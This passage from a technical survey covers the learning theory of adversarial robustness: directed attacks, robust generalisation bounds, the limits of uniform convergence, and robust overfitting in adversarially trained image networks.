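The maximum is at $a:b=(r/2-\varepsilon_{\mathrm{train}}):\gamma$. The training adversary weakens the signal and leaves the noise untouched, so the learner moves weight from the signal to the noise. With noise of variance 1, the robust test error is

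$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{(r/2-\varepsilon_{\mathrm{train}})(r/2-\varepsilon_{\mathrm{test}})}{\gamma}\right),$$

which rises with every increase in the training budget. Clarysse and colleagues simulated the case $d=1000$, $n=50$ and $r=12$, for which $\gamma$ is about 4.4. If the test budget is 4, the formula gives:

| Training budget | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | practically 0 | 0.3% |
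| 2 | practically 0 | 3% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 18% |

Training against the exact attack used at test time multiplies the robust error by about 60. The adversarially trained classifier reacts less to a change in the first coordinate, but only because it gives that coordinate less weight, and its margins shrink by more than it gains from the reduced sensitivity.

An $\ell_2$ attack has no such effect on separable data, because it weakens signal and noise directions alike. The harm comes from attacks aimed at the signal, which Clarysse and colleagues call directed. They prove the same result for small $\ell_1$ attacks, which perturb only the coordinate with the largest weight.

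Their theorem holds for every sample size below $d-1$ and does not identify the size at which adversarial training begins to help. The evidence for a turning point comes from image networks under visible attacks. When the adversary could change the brightness of bird pictures, adversarial training raised the robust error with fewer than 200 training images and lowered it with more. Small black masks on CIFAR-10 images gave the same pattern. Searching more thoroughly for the worst mask during training made the result worse, which is contrary to usual experience but matches the theory's prediction for directed attacks. These experiments used very small training sets, so they do not cast doubt on adversarial training with the full dataset and imperceptible perturbations.

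### When fitting noiseless data exactly is a mistake

Donhauser, Tifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation Can Hurt Robust Generalization Even When There Is No Noise*, show that fitting a training set exactly can raise the robust error even when every label is correct, so noisy labels are not the only reason to avoid an exact fit. Clarysse and colleagues cite this work as theoretical evidence that regularisation can give better robust accuracy than minimising the adversarial loss completely.

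Linear regression can be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations even when the labels contain no noise. Suppose the labels are exactly $x^\top\theta_0$, with $\|\theta_0\|_2=1$. The inputs are standard normal, and there are half as many examples as dimensions. The shortest weight vector that fits the data is the projection of $\theta_0$ onto the span of the training inputs. In high dimensions, this vector has a component of 0.5 along $\theta_0$ and another of length 0.5 at right angles to it. An adversary that moves inputs only at right angles to $\theta_0$ leaves the true label unchanged but can use the second component to change the model's prediction.

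Multiplying the fitted weights by a factor $c$ gives a standard risk of $1-c+c^2/2$. This is lowest at $c=1$, so without an adversary no rescaling improves on the exact fit. Near $c=1$ the standard risk barely changes, but the component that the adversary exploits shrinks in proportion to $c$. Shrinking the weights slightly therefore lowers the robust risk, however small the adversary's budget. For $\varepsilon=0.5$, reducing $c$ from 1 to 0.7 raises the standard risk from 0.50 to 0.55 and lowers the robust risk from 0.84 to 0.78.

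With unlimited data, the fitted weights would equal $\theta_0$ and this adversary would have no effect. Regularisation helps here because the sample leaves half the directions unobserved, which pulls the fitted weights away from $\theta_0$ even though the labels contain no noise.

### Counting only attacks that keep the true label

As Suggala and colleagues objected, the usual robust error also penalizes a classifier for perturbations that change the true label. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, calculate the error that remains when such perturbations are excluded. If the true label depends on $w_\star^\top x$, they allow only perturbations orthogonal to $w_\star$, which leave this score unchanged.

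Such an attack can exploit only the part of the learned weights $\hat w$ that is itself at right angles to $w_\star$. For an $\ell_2$ budget, it can change the classifier's answer on $x$ exactly when

$$\varepsilon\,\|\hat w_\perp\|_2\ge|\hat w^\top x| ,$$

where $\hat w_\perp$ is that part. With Gaussian inputs and noiseless labels, the restricted robust error at budget $\varepsilon$ equals the usual robust error at the smaller budget $\rho\,\varepsilon$. Here $\rho$ is the sine of the angle between $\hat w$ and $w_\star$.

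Suppose the inputs are standard normal, $\varepsilon=0.5$, and the cosine of that angle is 0.9. The classifier has a standard error of 14%, a usual robust error of 41% and a restricted robust error of 25%. With unlimited data, $\hat w$ would point exactly along $w_\star$. The standard error and the restricted robust error would then both be zero, but the usual robust error would still be 38%. Imperfect learning therefore accounts for all of the restricted robust error in this model, but only a small part of the usual robust error.

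The restriction excludes more attacks than a requirement to preserve the label would. An input far from the true boundary can move some way along $w_\star$ without changing class, and the restricted error ignores such attacks. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro therefore treat the restricted error as a lower bound on the vulnerability to label-preserving attacks, and the usual robust error as an upper bound. The directed attack of Clarysse and colleagues never changes the label but acts only along the true direction, so the usual robust error would count it and the restricted error would not.

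In another model, the learner sees features computed from hidden variables. Using more features can improve overall robustness while making particular inputs more vulnerable to label-preserving attacks. Whether more features help or hurt depends on which error is measured, and the effect can reverse when the number of features becomes very large.

### How far the Gaussian assumption reaches

All the exact formulas here assume Gaussian inputs or, in the work of Clarysse and colleagues, Gaussian noise around a fixed signal. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues call the assumption restrictive and defend it with universality results, which show that for many high-dimensional linear estimation problems the errors are the same as if the inputs were Gaussian. The intuition comes from the central limit theorem. A linear classifier's output depends on an input only through the weighted sum $w^\top x$,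 and a sum of many weakly dependent terms is close to normal even if the terms are not.

That intuition fails when a few coordinates dominate the sum, as they may under an $\ell_1$ penalty that sets most weights to zero. It also fails when all the coordinates share a source of variation, such as the contrast of a photograph. Suppose half the inputs have noise of variance 0.25 and the other half 1.75, so the average is 1. If the average margin after the attack is 3, the robust error is 0.58%, while a Gaussian calculation with variance 1 gives 0.13%. Adding dimensions does not remove the difference, because the variance changes for the whole input at once.

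This kind of universality also applies only to learners that use the input through weighted sums. In the Bernoulli model of Schmidt and colleagues, the Gaussian calculation gives the right rate for linear classifiers but does not cover the thresholding classifier, which does far better.

Tanner and colleagues found that, on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), the choice of which features to protect had effects similar to those in their block model. This supports the qualitative conclusion about unequal features more than it supports the exact curves.

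## When low robust training error guarantees low robust test error

The results so far assume a particular kind of distribution, usually Gaussian. Learning theory also has guarantees that hold for every distribution, including that of photographs. They bound the robust generalisation gap using only the class of models, the sample size and sometimes the norms of the weights. Such a bound is easy to derive for linear classifiers, and the adversary adds a single term to it. The bounds for deep networks are too large to be numerically useful, and there is a general argument that this style of proof cannot give small ones.

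### The extra term for linear classifiers

Training chooses the model after seeing the sample. Uniform convergence allows for this by limiting the gap for all models in a class at once, so that the limit holds for whichever model training returns. How large the limit must be depends on how well the class can fit noise, and Rademacher complexity measures this. Give each of the $n$ training examples a random sign $s_i=\pm1$, find the function in the class that correlates best with the signs, and average over the signs:

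$$\mathfrak R(\mathcal F)=\mathbb E_s\Big[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n s_i f(x_i,y_i)\Big].$$

For robust classification, $f(x,y)$ is the worst-case margin. Fix a margin $\rho>0$ in advance. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier in the class then has a robust error of at most

$$\text{(share of training examples with worst-case margin below }\rho)+\frac2\rho\,\mathfrak R(\mathcal F)+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

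Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, worked out the complexity of linear classifiers under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, and Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, extended the result to attacks in any $\ell_r$ norm. Let the class contain all weight vectors with $\|w\|_p\le W$. By the dual-norm identity, the adversary takes $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ off every margin, so the complexity is

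$$\mathbb E_s\Big[\sup_{\|w\|_p\le W}\big(w^\top u-\varepsilon v\|w\|_*\big)\Big],\qquad u=\frac1n\sum_i s_iy_ix_i,\quad v=\frac1n\sum_i s_i .$$

The supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema. The first part, $\sup w^\top u$, gives the complexity without an adversary. The second part is zero when $v$ is positive, and otherwise equals $\varepsilon|v|$ times the largest dual norm in the class. Since $v$ is an average of $n$ random signs, its mean absolute value is at most $1/\sqrt n$, and it is negative half the time. The adversary therefore adds at most

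$$\frac{\varepsilon W}{2\sqrt n}\,\max\big(1,\;d^{\,1-1/r-1/p}\big),$$

where the last factor is the largest dual norm of any $w$ with $\|w\|_p\le1$.

Awasthi and colleagues also prove that the robust complexity is at least the ordinary complexity, and at least the extra term divided by $\sqrt2$. The second bound holds because the class contains $-w$ whenever it contains $w$, so averaging the two cancels $w^\top u$ and leaves only the adversary's term.

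The extra term grows with the dimension only when $1/r+1/p<1$. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, it grows as $\sqrt d$ if the $\ell_2$ norm of the weights is limited, but limiting the $\ell_1$ norm prevents this growth. Under an $\ell_2$ attack, limiting the $\ell_2$ norm is enough to prevent it. Awasthi and colleagues therefore recommend penalising the dual of the attack norm, or an $\ell_p$ norm with a smaller $p$. Vilucchio and colleagues give similar advice based on exact error curves for Gaussian data. Yin and colleagues report that on MNIST an $\ell_1$ penalty reduced the robust generalisation gap and that the gap grew with the input dimension.

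The factor $\sqrt d$ usually doesn't increase the adversary's relative effect, because the length of the inputs usually grows as $\sqrt d$ too. If a typical pixel value is $a$, the ordinary complexity under an $\ell_2$ limit is about $Wa\sqrt{d/n}$, and an $\ell_\infty$ adversary adds at most $\varepsilon W\sqrt{d/n}/2$. The relative increase is therefore at most about $\varepsilon/(2a)$ in every dimension, or 3% with $\varepsilon=8/255$ and $a$ near one half. If the bound on test error is much larger for robust training than for ordinary training on such images, the reason must be smaller margins relative to the norm of the weights.

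These guarantees can also be loose. In the earlier example with $d=10{,}000$, $\sigma=4$ and $\varepsilon=0.35$, the label-weighted mean needs one example for ordinary classification and about three for robust classification. With $\rho$ set to the typical training margin, the complexity term alone stays above 1 until about 50 examples without an attack and about 140 with one. Because an error rate can't exceed 1, the bound gives no information below those sample sizes.

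### When no learner confined to the class succeeds

In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension (the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way) guarantees that low training error means low test error once the sample is large enough, whatever the distribution. As Yin and colleagues note, earlier work showed that an adversary does not raise the VC dimension of linear classifiers, so the guarantee still holds for them. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved in *VC Classes Are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that it does not hold for every class with finite VC dimension.

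A version of their construction uses $3m$ inputs on a line, all labeled $+1$ and spaced more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, so that the intervals of radius $\varepsilon$ around them do not overlap. The class contains one predictor for each choice of $m$ of the $3m$ intervals. That predictor outputs $+1$ everywhere except at one point in each chosen interval. No two predictors share an exceptional point, which is possible because an interval contains infinitely many points.

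This class has VC dimension 1. Labeling two points in all four ways would require two different predictors that output $-1$ at the first point, and the class contains no such pair.

The target is a predictor chosen at random from the class, and inputs are drawn uniformly from the $2m$ whose intervals contain none of its exceptional points. The target has zero robust error on this distribution. A learner sees $m$ examples and must return a member of the class, each of which is vulnerable on exactly $m$ of the $3m$ inputs. It can choose a predictor whose vulnerable inputs are all unseen, which has zero robust training error. But at least half of the unseen inputs are among the $2m$ that can be drawn, and the learner cannot tell which. On average, at least $m/2$ of the predictor's vulnerable inputs are among those $2m$, so its expected robust error is at least 25%. For $m=100$, a sample contains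 about 79 distinct inputs and the expected error is about 27%.

One class can cause this failure at every sample size. It has a separate group of intervals on the line for each $m$, and every predictor built for one group has an exceptional point in every interval of the others, so it is not robust there. The exceptional points are still all different, and the VC dimension is still 1. For every $n$ and every learner confined to the class, there is a distribution on which that learner fails after $n$ examples, even if it minimises the empirical robust risk. But the distribution depends on $n$ and on the learner. On any one of these distributions, the sample eventually contains all $2m$ inputs, and a learner that minimises the empirical robust risk then succeeds.

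The classifier that always predicts $+1$ has no robust error in any of these problems, but it is not in the class. Montasser and colleagues prove more generally that, for every class of finite VC dimension and every kind of perturbation, there is a learner that succeeds if it may return a predictor outside the class.

1. For every small subset of the training set, it finds a member of the class that is robustly correct on that subset. The size of the subsets depends on the VC dimension but not on $n$. This gives a finite list of predictors.
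2. It replaces every training input by all its allowed perturbations. A finite list of predictors can distinguish only finitely many kinds of point, so the learner keeps one point of each kind.
3. Whatever weights one puts on these points, some predictor in the list is right on at least two thirds of the total weight. This follows from ordinary VC theory, because each perturbed point now counts separately.
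4. Boosting, a standard way of combining weak predictors, then produces a majority vote that is right at every point. The vote is therefore robustly correct on the whole training set.
5. A vote among a few predictors is enough, and each of them depends on only a few training examples. If $k$ of the $n$ examples determine a predictor that is robustly correct on all the others, its robust error is at most of order $k\log n/n$.

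The last step replaces uniform convergence over the class. In the original proof, $k$ can grow exponentially with the VC dimension. Hanneke and Shaeiri recently removed this exponential growth by showing that, in the worst case, robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, to within an order of magnitude. Their learner must also use predictors outside the class.

The negative result concerns learners confined to a class, as adversarial training of a network with a fixed architecture is, but there is little evidence that it explains why such training generalises poorly. The construction needs, for every subset of intervals, a predictor that fails at isolated points in those intervals, and nobody has shown that trained networks resemble this. The result does establish that finite VC dimension alone cannot justify minimising the empirical robust risk. Awasthi and colleagues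 cite it as a reason to doubt that VC dimension explains robust generalisation, and turn to margins and norms instead.

### Norm-based bounds for deep networks

Deep networks are harder because the worst perturbation depends on the input and changes with the weights. Yin and colleagues prove that if one limits only the product of the layers' spectral norms to $s$ (the spectral norm of a layer is the most by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector), the robust complexity under an $\ell_\infty$ attack is at least of order

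$$s\left(\frac{\|X\|_F}{n}+\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac dn}\right),$$

where $\|X\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared input values. They contrast the factor $\sqrt d$ with an ordinary bound that depends on the dimension only through a logarithm. The contrast is not quite like for like, because the ordinary bound also limits a second norm of each layer and keeps $\|X\|_F$ as a separate factor. For images, $\|X\|_F/n$ itself grows as $\sqrt{d/n}$.

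For networks with one hidden layer, the general upper bound of Awasthi and colleagues grows with the square root of both the dimension and the number of hidden units. Changing the norm on the weights does not remove this growth.

Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023), in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, obtained a bound for networks of any depth that is almost the same as the ordinary one. PAC-Bayesian proofs add random noise to the trained weights and show that the margins hardly change. With an adversary, changing the weights also changes the attack, and the two changes together might alter the output a great deal. Their solution is to compare worst-case margins instead of outputs. Let $g_w(x)$ be the margin of the network with weights $w$, and let $x'$ be the worst perturbed input for $w$. Another network's worst-case margin is at most its margin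 at $x'$, so

$$\min g_{w'}-\min g_w\;\le\;g_{w'}(x')-g_w(x') .$$

The same holds with $w$ and $w'$ exchanged, so the worst-case margin is as stable under weight noise as the margin at a fixed perturbed input. Earlier work had already bounded how much weight noise can change the margin at a fixed input.

For a network with $L$ layers of width at most $h$, inputs of length at most $B$ and an $\ell_2$ attack, the gap between the robust test error and the share of training examples with a worst-case margin of at most $\gamma$ is, up to a constant and a small term, at most

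$$\sqrt{\frac{(B+\varepsilon)^2L^2h\log(Lh)\,\Phi}{\gamma^2n}},\qquad \Phi=\prod_{i=1}^L\|W_i\|_2^2\;\sum_{i=1}^L\frac{\|W_i\|_F^2}{\|W_i\|_2^2}.$$

Here $W_i$ is the weight matrix of layer $i$, $\|W_i\|_2$ is its spectral norm, and $\|W_i\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Setting $\varepsilon=0$ gives the ordinary bound.

Earlier robust bounds had additional terms or assumptions, so it seemed that those terms might explain the larger robust gap. Xiao and colleagues argue that these terms were only artefacts of the proofs. The change from $B$ to $B+\varepsilon$ is small, so the remaining explanations are the smaller margin $\gamma$ and larger spectral complexity $\Phi$ of adversarially trained networks. They think the likely cause is $\Phi$ normalised by the margin. To test this, they trained VGG-19, a deep convolutional network, on three image datasets, including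 CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gap (points) | 1.13 | 9.21 | 23.61 |
| Ordinary bound | $1.33\times10^4$ | $1.34\times10^9$ | $3.41\times10^{11}$ |
| Robust gap (points) | 9.67 | 51.41 | 78.82 |
| Robust bound | $3.23\times10^4$ | $5.97\times10^{10}$ | $1.66\times10^{13}$ |

The bounds rank the three datasets correctly, and for each dataset the bound is larger for adversarial training than for standard training. But the bounds exceed 1, so they place no useful limit on an error rate, which can never be above 1. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that norm-based bounds are far too large with or without an adversary.

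The ratios also fit the explanation badly. From ordinary to adversarial training, the gap grows by a factor of 8.6 on MNIST, 5.6 on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100, while the bound grows by factors of 2.4, 45 and 49. The bound therefore grows by the smallest factor on MNIST, where the gap grows by the largest. Three datasets are too few to show whether the explanation is right, and a network with a larger $\Phi$ may generalise badly for some other reason. An experiment that lowered $\Phi$ while keeping the robust training error fixed would be better evidence.

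### The objection to uniform convergence

*Uniform Convergence May Be Unable to Explain Generalization in Deep Learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) gives a reason to doubt that better proofs would shrink these numbers. It constructs problems, the first with a linear classifier, in which gradient descent generalises almost perfectly but every uniform convergence bound is close to its maximum. This holds even if the bound covers only the classifiers that the algorithm is likely to return.

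The Gaussian model shows how this can happen. Write each training input as $y_i\theta$ plus noise, and make a second training set by reversing the sign of all the noise. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the second set is exactly as likely as the first. In the example with $d=10{,}000$ and $\sigma=4$, take the label-weighted mean of four examples. Its margin on a fresh input is about 10,000 and practically always positive. On the reversed examples, the noise that the learner absorbed counts against it, and the margin is about

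$$d\Big(1-\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Big)=-30{,}000 .$$

The classifier gets all four reversed examples wrong, although its error on the distribution is practically zero. A uniform bound has to cover every likely combination of classifier and training set, including this one, where the training and test errors differ by about 100 percentage points. The classifier's error on its own training set is zero, so its actual gap is practically zero.

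In this combination the training error is larger than the test error, which would be harmless if the goal were only to rule out a high test error. But Rademacher complexity bounds the difference in both directions, so the complexity cannot be small here.

Without an adversary, the reversed examples have negative margins when the learner has fewer than 16 training examples. An $\ell_\infty$ attack with $\varepsilon=0.35$ raises that threshold to about 25, although the learner is already robust on fresh inputs with three or four training examples.

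Nagarajan and Kolter also trained networks on growing subsets of MNIST and found that several published norm-based bounds increased with the number of examples $n$, while the test error fell. The bounds increased because the norms of the trained weights grew too quickly for the factor $1/\sqrt n$ to offset.

Their experiments concerned ordinary training, where the real gap is small and a huge bound is plainly too loose. Adversarially trained image networks do have a large gap, so a large bound is less obviously too loose. It is still poor evidence about what causes the gap, because the same kind of bound can be large when the gap is zero. Likewise, the lower bounds on robust Rademacher complexity show that uniform convergence is slow, but this does not imply that the classifier found by training generalises badly. The next section covers stability arguments, which depend on the training algorithm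 rather than on a whole class of classifiers.

### A central limit theorem for the empirical robust risk

For one trained network, a held-out test set avoids all these difficulties. With 10,000 fresh images, the measured error under a given attack has a standard error of at most half a percentage point. The lowest robust risk attainable on the training set is harder to analyse, because the classifier depends on the same data. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026) describes how this minimum varies from sample to sample.

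The theorem allows every measurable function as a classifier, including functions that assign probabilities to the classes, and the loss is the probability given to the wrong classes. The adversary incurs a penalty for moving an input from $x$ to $x'$, for example $(\|x-x'\|_2/\varepsilon)^q$ with $q>1$, instead of having a hard limit on the distance. This penalty must be strictly convex and grow faster than the distance. Let $R_n$ be the lowest risk on a sample, with the adversary's penalties subtracted, and $R$ the lowest such risk on the distribution.

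For two classes, their formulas express $R_n$ in terms of pairs of training examples from opposite classes. The adversary moves both members of a pair to the point halfway between them, where the classifier cannot tell them apart and so gets one of the two wrong. Each pair contributes one error minus the penalty for the moves, and $R_n$ is the largest total over all pairings, divided by $n$.

Kim and Kwon prove that

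$$\sqrt n\,\big(R_n-\mathbb E R_n\big)$$

converges to a normal distribution with mean zero. Its variance is that of the best robust classifier's loss on a single random example, again after subtracting the adversary's cost. The proof requires a unique solution to the dual problem, the linear optimisation problem that corresponds to the learner's choice of classifier. They establish uniqueness for two classes that have densities and connected supports, provided that the adversary's best attack on the distribution leaves some of the data unpaired.

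The theorem is centred at $\mathbb E R_n$, the average of the minimum over samples, not at the population risk $R$. Since each sample has its own best classifier, $\mathbb E R_n$ is at most $R$, and the difference can be large. Suppose two Gaussian classes have $\|\theta\|_2=3$, $\sigma=1$ and $d=10{,}000$, and the cost is $(\|x-x'\|_2/6)^2$. At the population level, the adversary can shift both means to zero at a cost of 0.25 per example and force an error of 50%, so $R$ is at least $0.5-0.25=0.25$. In a sample, the adversary gains from pairing two examples only if they are less than about 8.5 apart, and typical distances are about 141, so $R_n$ is practically certain to be zero for any sample one could collect. A confidence interval based on the fluctuations of $R_n$ would therefore not contain $R$.

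A second theorem of Kim and Kwon is centred at a population risk, but only after random noise with a fixed, smooth distribution is added to the inputs, both in the sample and in the population. The theorem also assumes that the tails of the data are not too heavy. It describes robust risk for the noisy inputs and does not remove the bias for the original ones.

Neither theorem covers the usual hard budget, under which tiny changes in the data can make the risk jump. Kim and Kwon give an example with three equally likely classes, each a single point in the plane, and an $\ell_1$ budget of 1. If the points are $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, the adversary can move all of them to the origin, and the lowest robust risk is 2/3. If the third point is moved outwards by any amount, the adversary can no longer make it coincide with either of the others, and the risk falls to 1/3. A large exponent $q$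 approximates the hard budget, but a constant in their bounds then grows roughly as $q/\varepsilon$.

They also bound how much worse the classifier that is best on the sample can do on the distribution than the best possible classifier. If the data have a finite third moment, this expected excess population risk is at most of order $n^{-1/2}$ in one dimension, $n^{-1/2}\sqrt{\log n}$ in two, and $n^{-1/d}$ in three or more. In ten dimensions, halving the bound takes about 1,000 times as many examples. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 input values, the factor has 925 digits. If the data have bounded support and an effective dimension slightly below 20, the rate improves to $n^{-1/20}$, but halving the bound still takes about a million times as many examples. These are upper bounds, so real learning may be much faster. The slow rate applies when every possible classifier is allowed, and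 Kim and Kwon leave the extension to neural networks for future work.

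## Overfitting in adversarially trained deep networks

Training for as long as possible is a bad idea in adversarial training, though it is the usual advice for deep networks because their test error keeps falling or levels off even after they fit the training set exactly. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that the robust test error reached its minimum shortly after the first cut in the learning rate and then rose, while the robust training loss kept falling. They named this robust overfitting and observed it on four image datasets.

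| Dataset | Attack | Lowest robust test error | At the end of training | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | $\ell_\infty$ | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 |
| SVHN | $\ell_2$ | 25.2% | 26.4% | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$ | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$ | 28.4% | 31.1% | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$ | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_2$ | 56.8% | 62.5% | 5.7 |
| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$ | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 |
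| ImageNet | $\ell_2$ | 63.0% | 94.8% | 31.8 |

The $\ell_\infty$ budget was 4/255 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and 8/255 for the other datasets. The figures for the end of training are averages over the last five epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training set). For ImageNet, Rice and colleagues started from public models and trained them further. The final error of these networks under the $\ell_\infty$ attack fluctuated by about 9 points, so the size of that rise is uncertain.

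### Early stopping and other remedies

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means using the network as it was at the epoch with the lowest robust error. The table's lowest errors come from choosing that epoch on the test set, so they slightly understate the true error. To measure this bias, Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and used them to choose the epoch for a smaller network. Its robust test error was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% when they chose the epoch on the test set.

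Early stopping also changed how newer training methods compared with ordinary adversarial training. The strongest competing method at the time was TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues derived from their bound on robust error. Its published robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10 came from an early checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust error rose from 44.1% to 50.6%. The best checkpoint of ordinary adversarial training had a robust error of 42.3% with the same architecture and attack as in the TRADES evaluation. Comparing an early TRADES checkpoint with a fully trained ordinary model would have suggested a gain of about 8 points, but there was no gain when both stopped early.

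Rice and colleagues conclude that early stopping matches the gains of virtually all recent algorithms. Their direct evidence is mainly a comparison with TRADES, which is reasonable support because TRADES was the leading method. The comparison does not cover methods published after 2020.

They also tried standard remedies for overfitting on CIFAR-10, tuning the strength of each penalty and augmentation:

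| Remedy | Lowest robust test error | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| $\ell_1$ penalty on the weights | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| $\ell_2$ penalty on the weights | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Cutout (hiding a random patch of each image) | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup (averaging pairs of images and their labels) | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| Extra images labelled by a classifier | 40.2% | 47.1% |

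None of the remedies beat early stopping when training ran to the end. Penalties strong enough to stop the error from rising also kept the network from fitting the data well. Extra data, which the next section covers, was the only remedy that clearly improved on early stopping when the two were combined. The final error with extra data was high mostly because the error fluctuated from epoch to epoch, not because it rose steadily.

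Lowering the learning rate gradually instead of in steps made the curves smoother, but the robust test error still rose, and its minimum was higher. Making the network wider lowered the minimum and, beyond a certain width, the final error, but a large difference between them remained at every width. Training for longer and using a larger network both allow a closer fit to the training set, but only longer training made the robust test error worse, so network size alone cannot explain the overfitting.

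### Why a population analysis cannot show the rise

In the population limit, the empirical and population robust risks are the same function, so training cannot lower one while raising the other. Training might still raise the population risk, for instance if its steps are too large, but the training curve would then rise too.

An analysis needs a finite sample to show the effect, but a finite sample alone is not enough. Most of the exact results in earlier sections describe the minimiser of the empirical risk, where training ends, rather than the path to it. They can still suggest why stopping early helps. In the earlier example of regression without label noise, shrinking the fitted weights lowered the robust risk. Gradient descent from zero passes through smaller weights before it reaches the full fit, so stopping it early has a similar effect.

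### How one training example affects the result

Algorithmic stability bounds the generalisation gap in a way that takes the training procedure into account. Suppose we train a model on $n$ examples, then replace one of them with a fresh example $z$ and train again. The first model was not trained on $z$, so its average loss on $z$ is its population risk. The second model was trained on $z$, so its average loss on $z$ is an empirical risk. The average difference between the two losses is therefore the expected generalisation gap, which is small if replacing an example hardly changes the model.

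The following argument applies to an ordinary convex loss and a single pass of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using one example at a time.

1. Both runs start from the same weights and use the examples in the same order. They are identical until they reach the replaced example.
2. At that example they follow different gradients. If the learning rate is $a$ and no gradient is longer than $L$, the two weight vectors end up at most $2aL$ apart.
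3. From then on both runs use the same examples. If the gradient changes smoothly with the weights and $a$ is small enough, a shared step never moves the two weight vectors further apart.

After $T$ steps, the chance that the runs have reached the replaced example is $T/n$, so the gap is at most $2aL^2T/n$.

The third step fails because the robust loss is not smooth. Its gradient is the ordinary gradient at the worst perturbed input, and that input can jump when the weights change slightly. For example, with logistic loss, a single weight $w$ and a single input $x$, the gradient of the robust loss is $(\varepsilon-yx)/2$ when $w$ is just above zero. When $w$ is just below zero, the adversary pushes $x$ the other way and the gradient is $-(\varepsilon+yx)/2$. The two gradients differ by $\varepsilon$ however close the two values of $w$ are.

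In general, the gradients at two nearby weight vectors can differ by an extra $J=2\varepsilon L_x$, where $L_x$ measures how fast the gradient of the ordinary loss changes with the input. Every shared step can then add $aJ$ to the distance between the runs. Wang and colleagues compare the two bounds that earlier researchers had derived for convex robust losses, up to constants:

$$aJLT+\frac{aL^2T}{n}\qquad\text{and}\qquad aL^2\sqrt T+\frac{aL^2T}{n}.$$

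Xiao, Fan and colleagues published the bound containing $J$ in 2022. Xing, Song and Cheng published the other, which doesn't depend on the perturbation budget, in 2021. The first term of each bound does not shrink as $n$ grows, so for a fixed number of steps neither guarantees that more data would close the gap.

These bounds use the largest possible gradient and so take the same value for every data distribution. Wang and colleagues replace part of this worst case with quantities that depend on the data. For convex losses their bound is of order

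$$aJLT+\frac{1}{n}\Big(a\sigma LT+a\sqrt J\,L^{3/2}T+L\sqrt{arT}\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ measures how much the gradient varies from example to example, and $r$ is how far the robust risk at the starting weights lies above its minimum. Without an adversary, and with little variation between examples, only the last term remains, and it grows as $\sqrt T$ instead of $T$. For non-convex losses, the bound also depends on the curvature of the robust loss at the starting weights and on the robust risk of the trained model.

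Wang and colleagues state that the non-convex bound shrinks as a power of $n$ in a single pass, which holds without an adversary. With a fixed positive budget, however, one factor in their formula grows with $n$ and cancels the decrease, so the bound stays roughly constant. As in the convex case, the jump in the gradient keeps the bound from shrinking.

Their experiments agree with two of the predictions. On several image datasets, adversarial training with a budget of even 2/255 produced a much larger gap than ordinary training, and the gap widened as the budget grew. They also altered both training and test images with small perturbations designed to stop adversarial training from producing a robust model. Where the perturbations worked, the gap on the altered data shrank, which a bound that ignores the distribution could not have predicted.

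Stability gives a reason why adversarial training is more sensitive to individual examples, but it does not explain why overfitting begins when it does. The terms in the convex bound grow with the sum of the learning rates over all steps. A common schedule, used in the experiments below, trains for 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1, then 50 at 0.01 and 50 at 0.001, so 95% of that sum comes before the first cut. If extended to this schedule, the bound hardly grows after the first cut, which is when the robust test error starts to rise. The bound also assumes a convex loss and a single pass over the data, whereas these networks have non-convex losses and train for many passes. A later section covers how much adversarially trained networks vary from one training set to another.

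### Memorising robustness around the training points

Li and Li (2025), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, start from a pattern also seen in the CIFAR-10 network of Schmidt and colleagues. The network fits the attacked training images almost perfectly and does badly on attacked test images, but still classifies most unperturbed test images correctly.

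Li and Li describe a classifier that would behave this way. It is built from an ordinary classifier that is accurate but not robust. Within a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around each training input, it outputs that training example's label. Everywhere else, it uses the ordinary classifier. If the classes are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, balls of different classes do not overlap, so the combined classifier has no robust training error and makes few mistakes on unperturbed test inputs. An adversary can still fool it on fresh inputs, which mostly lie outside the balls.

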